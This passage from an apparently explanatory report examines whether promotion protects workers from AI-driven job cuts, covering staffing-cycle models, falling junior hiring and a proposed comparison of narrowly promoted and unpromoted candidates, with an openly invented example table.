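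If the firm fills the post, the specialist who gets it is safe from this round of cuts. Seven of the other 19 lose their jobs, whichever specialist the firm promotes. Sending all 20 on a management course could change who gets the post but would not create another one. Advising a specialist to seek promotion can therefore help that person, but the same advice cannot protect all 20.

When a career starts also matters. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms in which juniors learn on the job and replace seniors who leave. If AI makes staff much more productive, firms stop hiring juniors for a while, later run short of seniors, and then hire many juniors at once. People who start out during the freeze become a "lost cohort" with few chances to learn, while those who follow benefit from the shortage of seniors. If AI instead helps juniors learn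 faster, firms permanently need fewer juniors for each senior. In either case, once the model settles down, yearly promotions only replace the seniors who leave.

A shortage of seniors helps only people who already have a first job, and junior employment at firms that use AI has fallen since 2022. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) says that tasks such as basic contract review teach juniors the judgement that senior jobs require. It suggests that call centres could start beginners on correcting an AI agent's work, and later promote them to evaluate its quality and supervise operations. It is unknown whether firms will pay to rebuild careers this way. Rost and Stephany suggest that experienced staff might delegate to AI the work they used to give juniors. The remaining junior jobs might then require independent problem-solving from the first day, which would exclude people who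 need a job to learn it.

### How to test the effect of promotion

Comparing promoted candidates with those who narrowly missed the same post, as suggested earlier for measuring exposure, could also show whether promotion protects people from AI. Candidates whom the employer scored almost equally probably had similar prospects beforehand. Researchers would need to record employment and pay as well as tasks, for several years before and after the decision.

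Promotion might make a job more secure even without AI, so the study should cover firms that use AI heavily and firms that hardly use it. The table shows invented rates of job loss over three years.

| | Promoted | Narrowly missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI heavily | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| Firms that hardly use AI | 4% | 9% | 5 points |

Only the additional 3 points would be evidence of protection from AI, and only if the two kinds of firm were otherwise similar. Reliably detecting a difference this size would take about 2,600 people in each of the four groups, so one company's records would not be enough. The researchers should also separate dismissals from resignations, because a disappointed candidate may leave by choice. Even a large benefit would not mean that more applications for promotion would save more jobs, because the runner-up missed the post when someone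 else got it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger divided the change in junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI into hiring, departures and internal promotions. Promotion rates rose slightly compared with other firms, though the effect was small next to the fall in hiring. The rise may have occurred simply because these firms hired fewer beginners, leaving a larger proportion of juniors with enough experience to move up. This suggests that juniors already at these firms could still win promotion. It does not show whether promotion made them safer, because the study compared firms rather than juniors who were promoted with those who were not.
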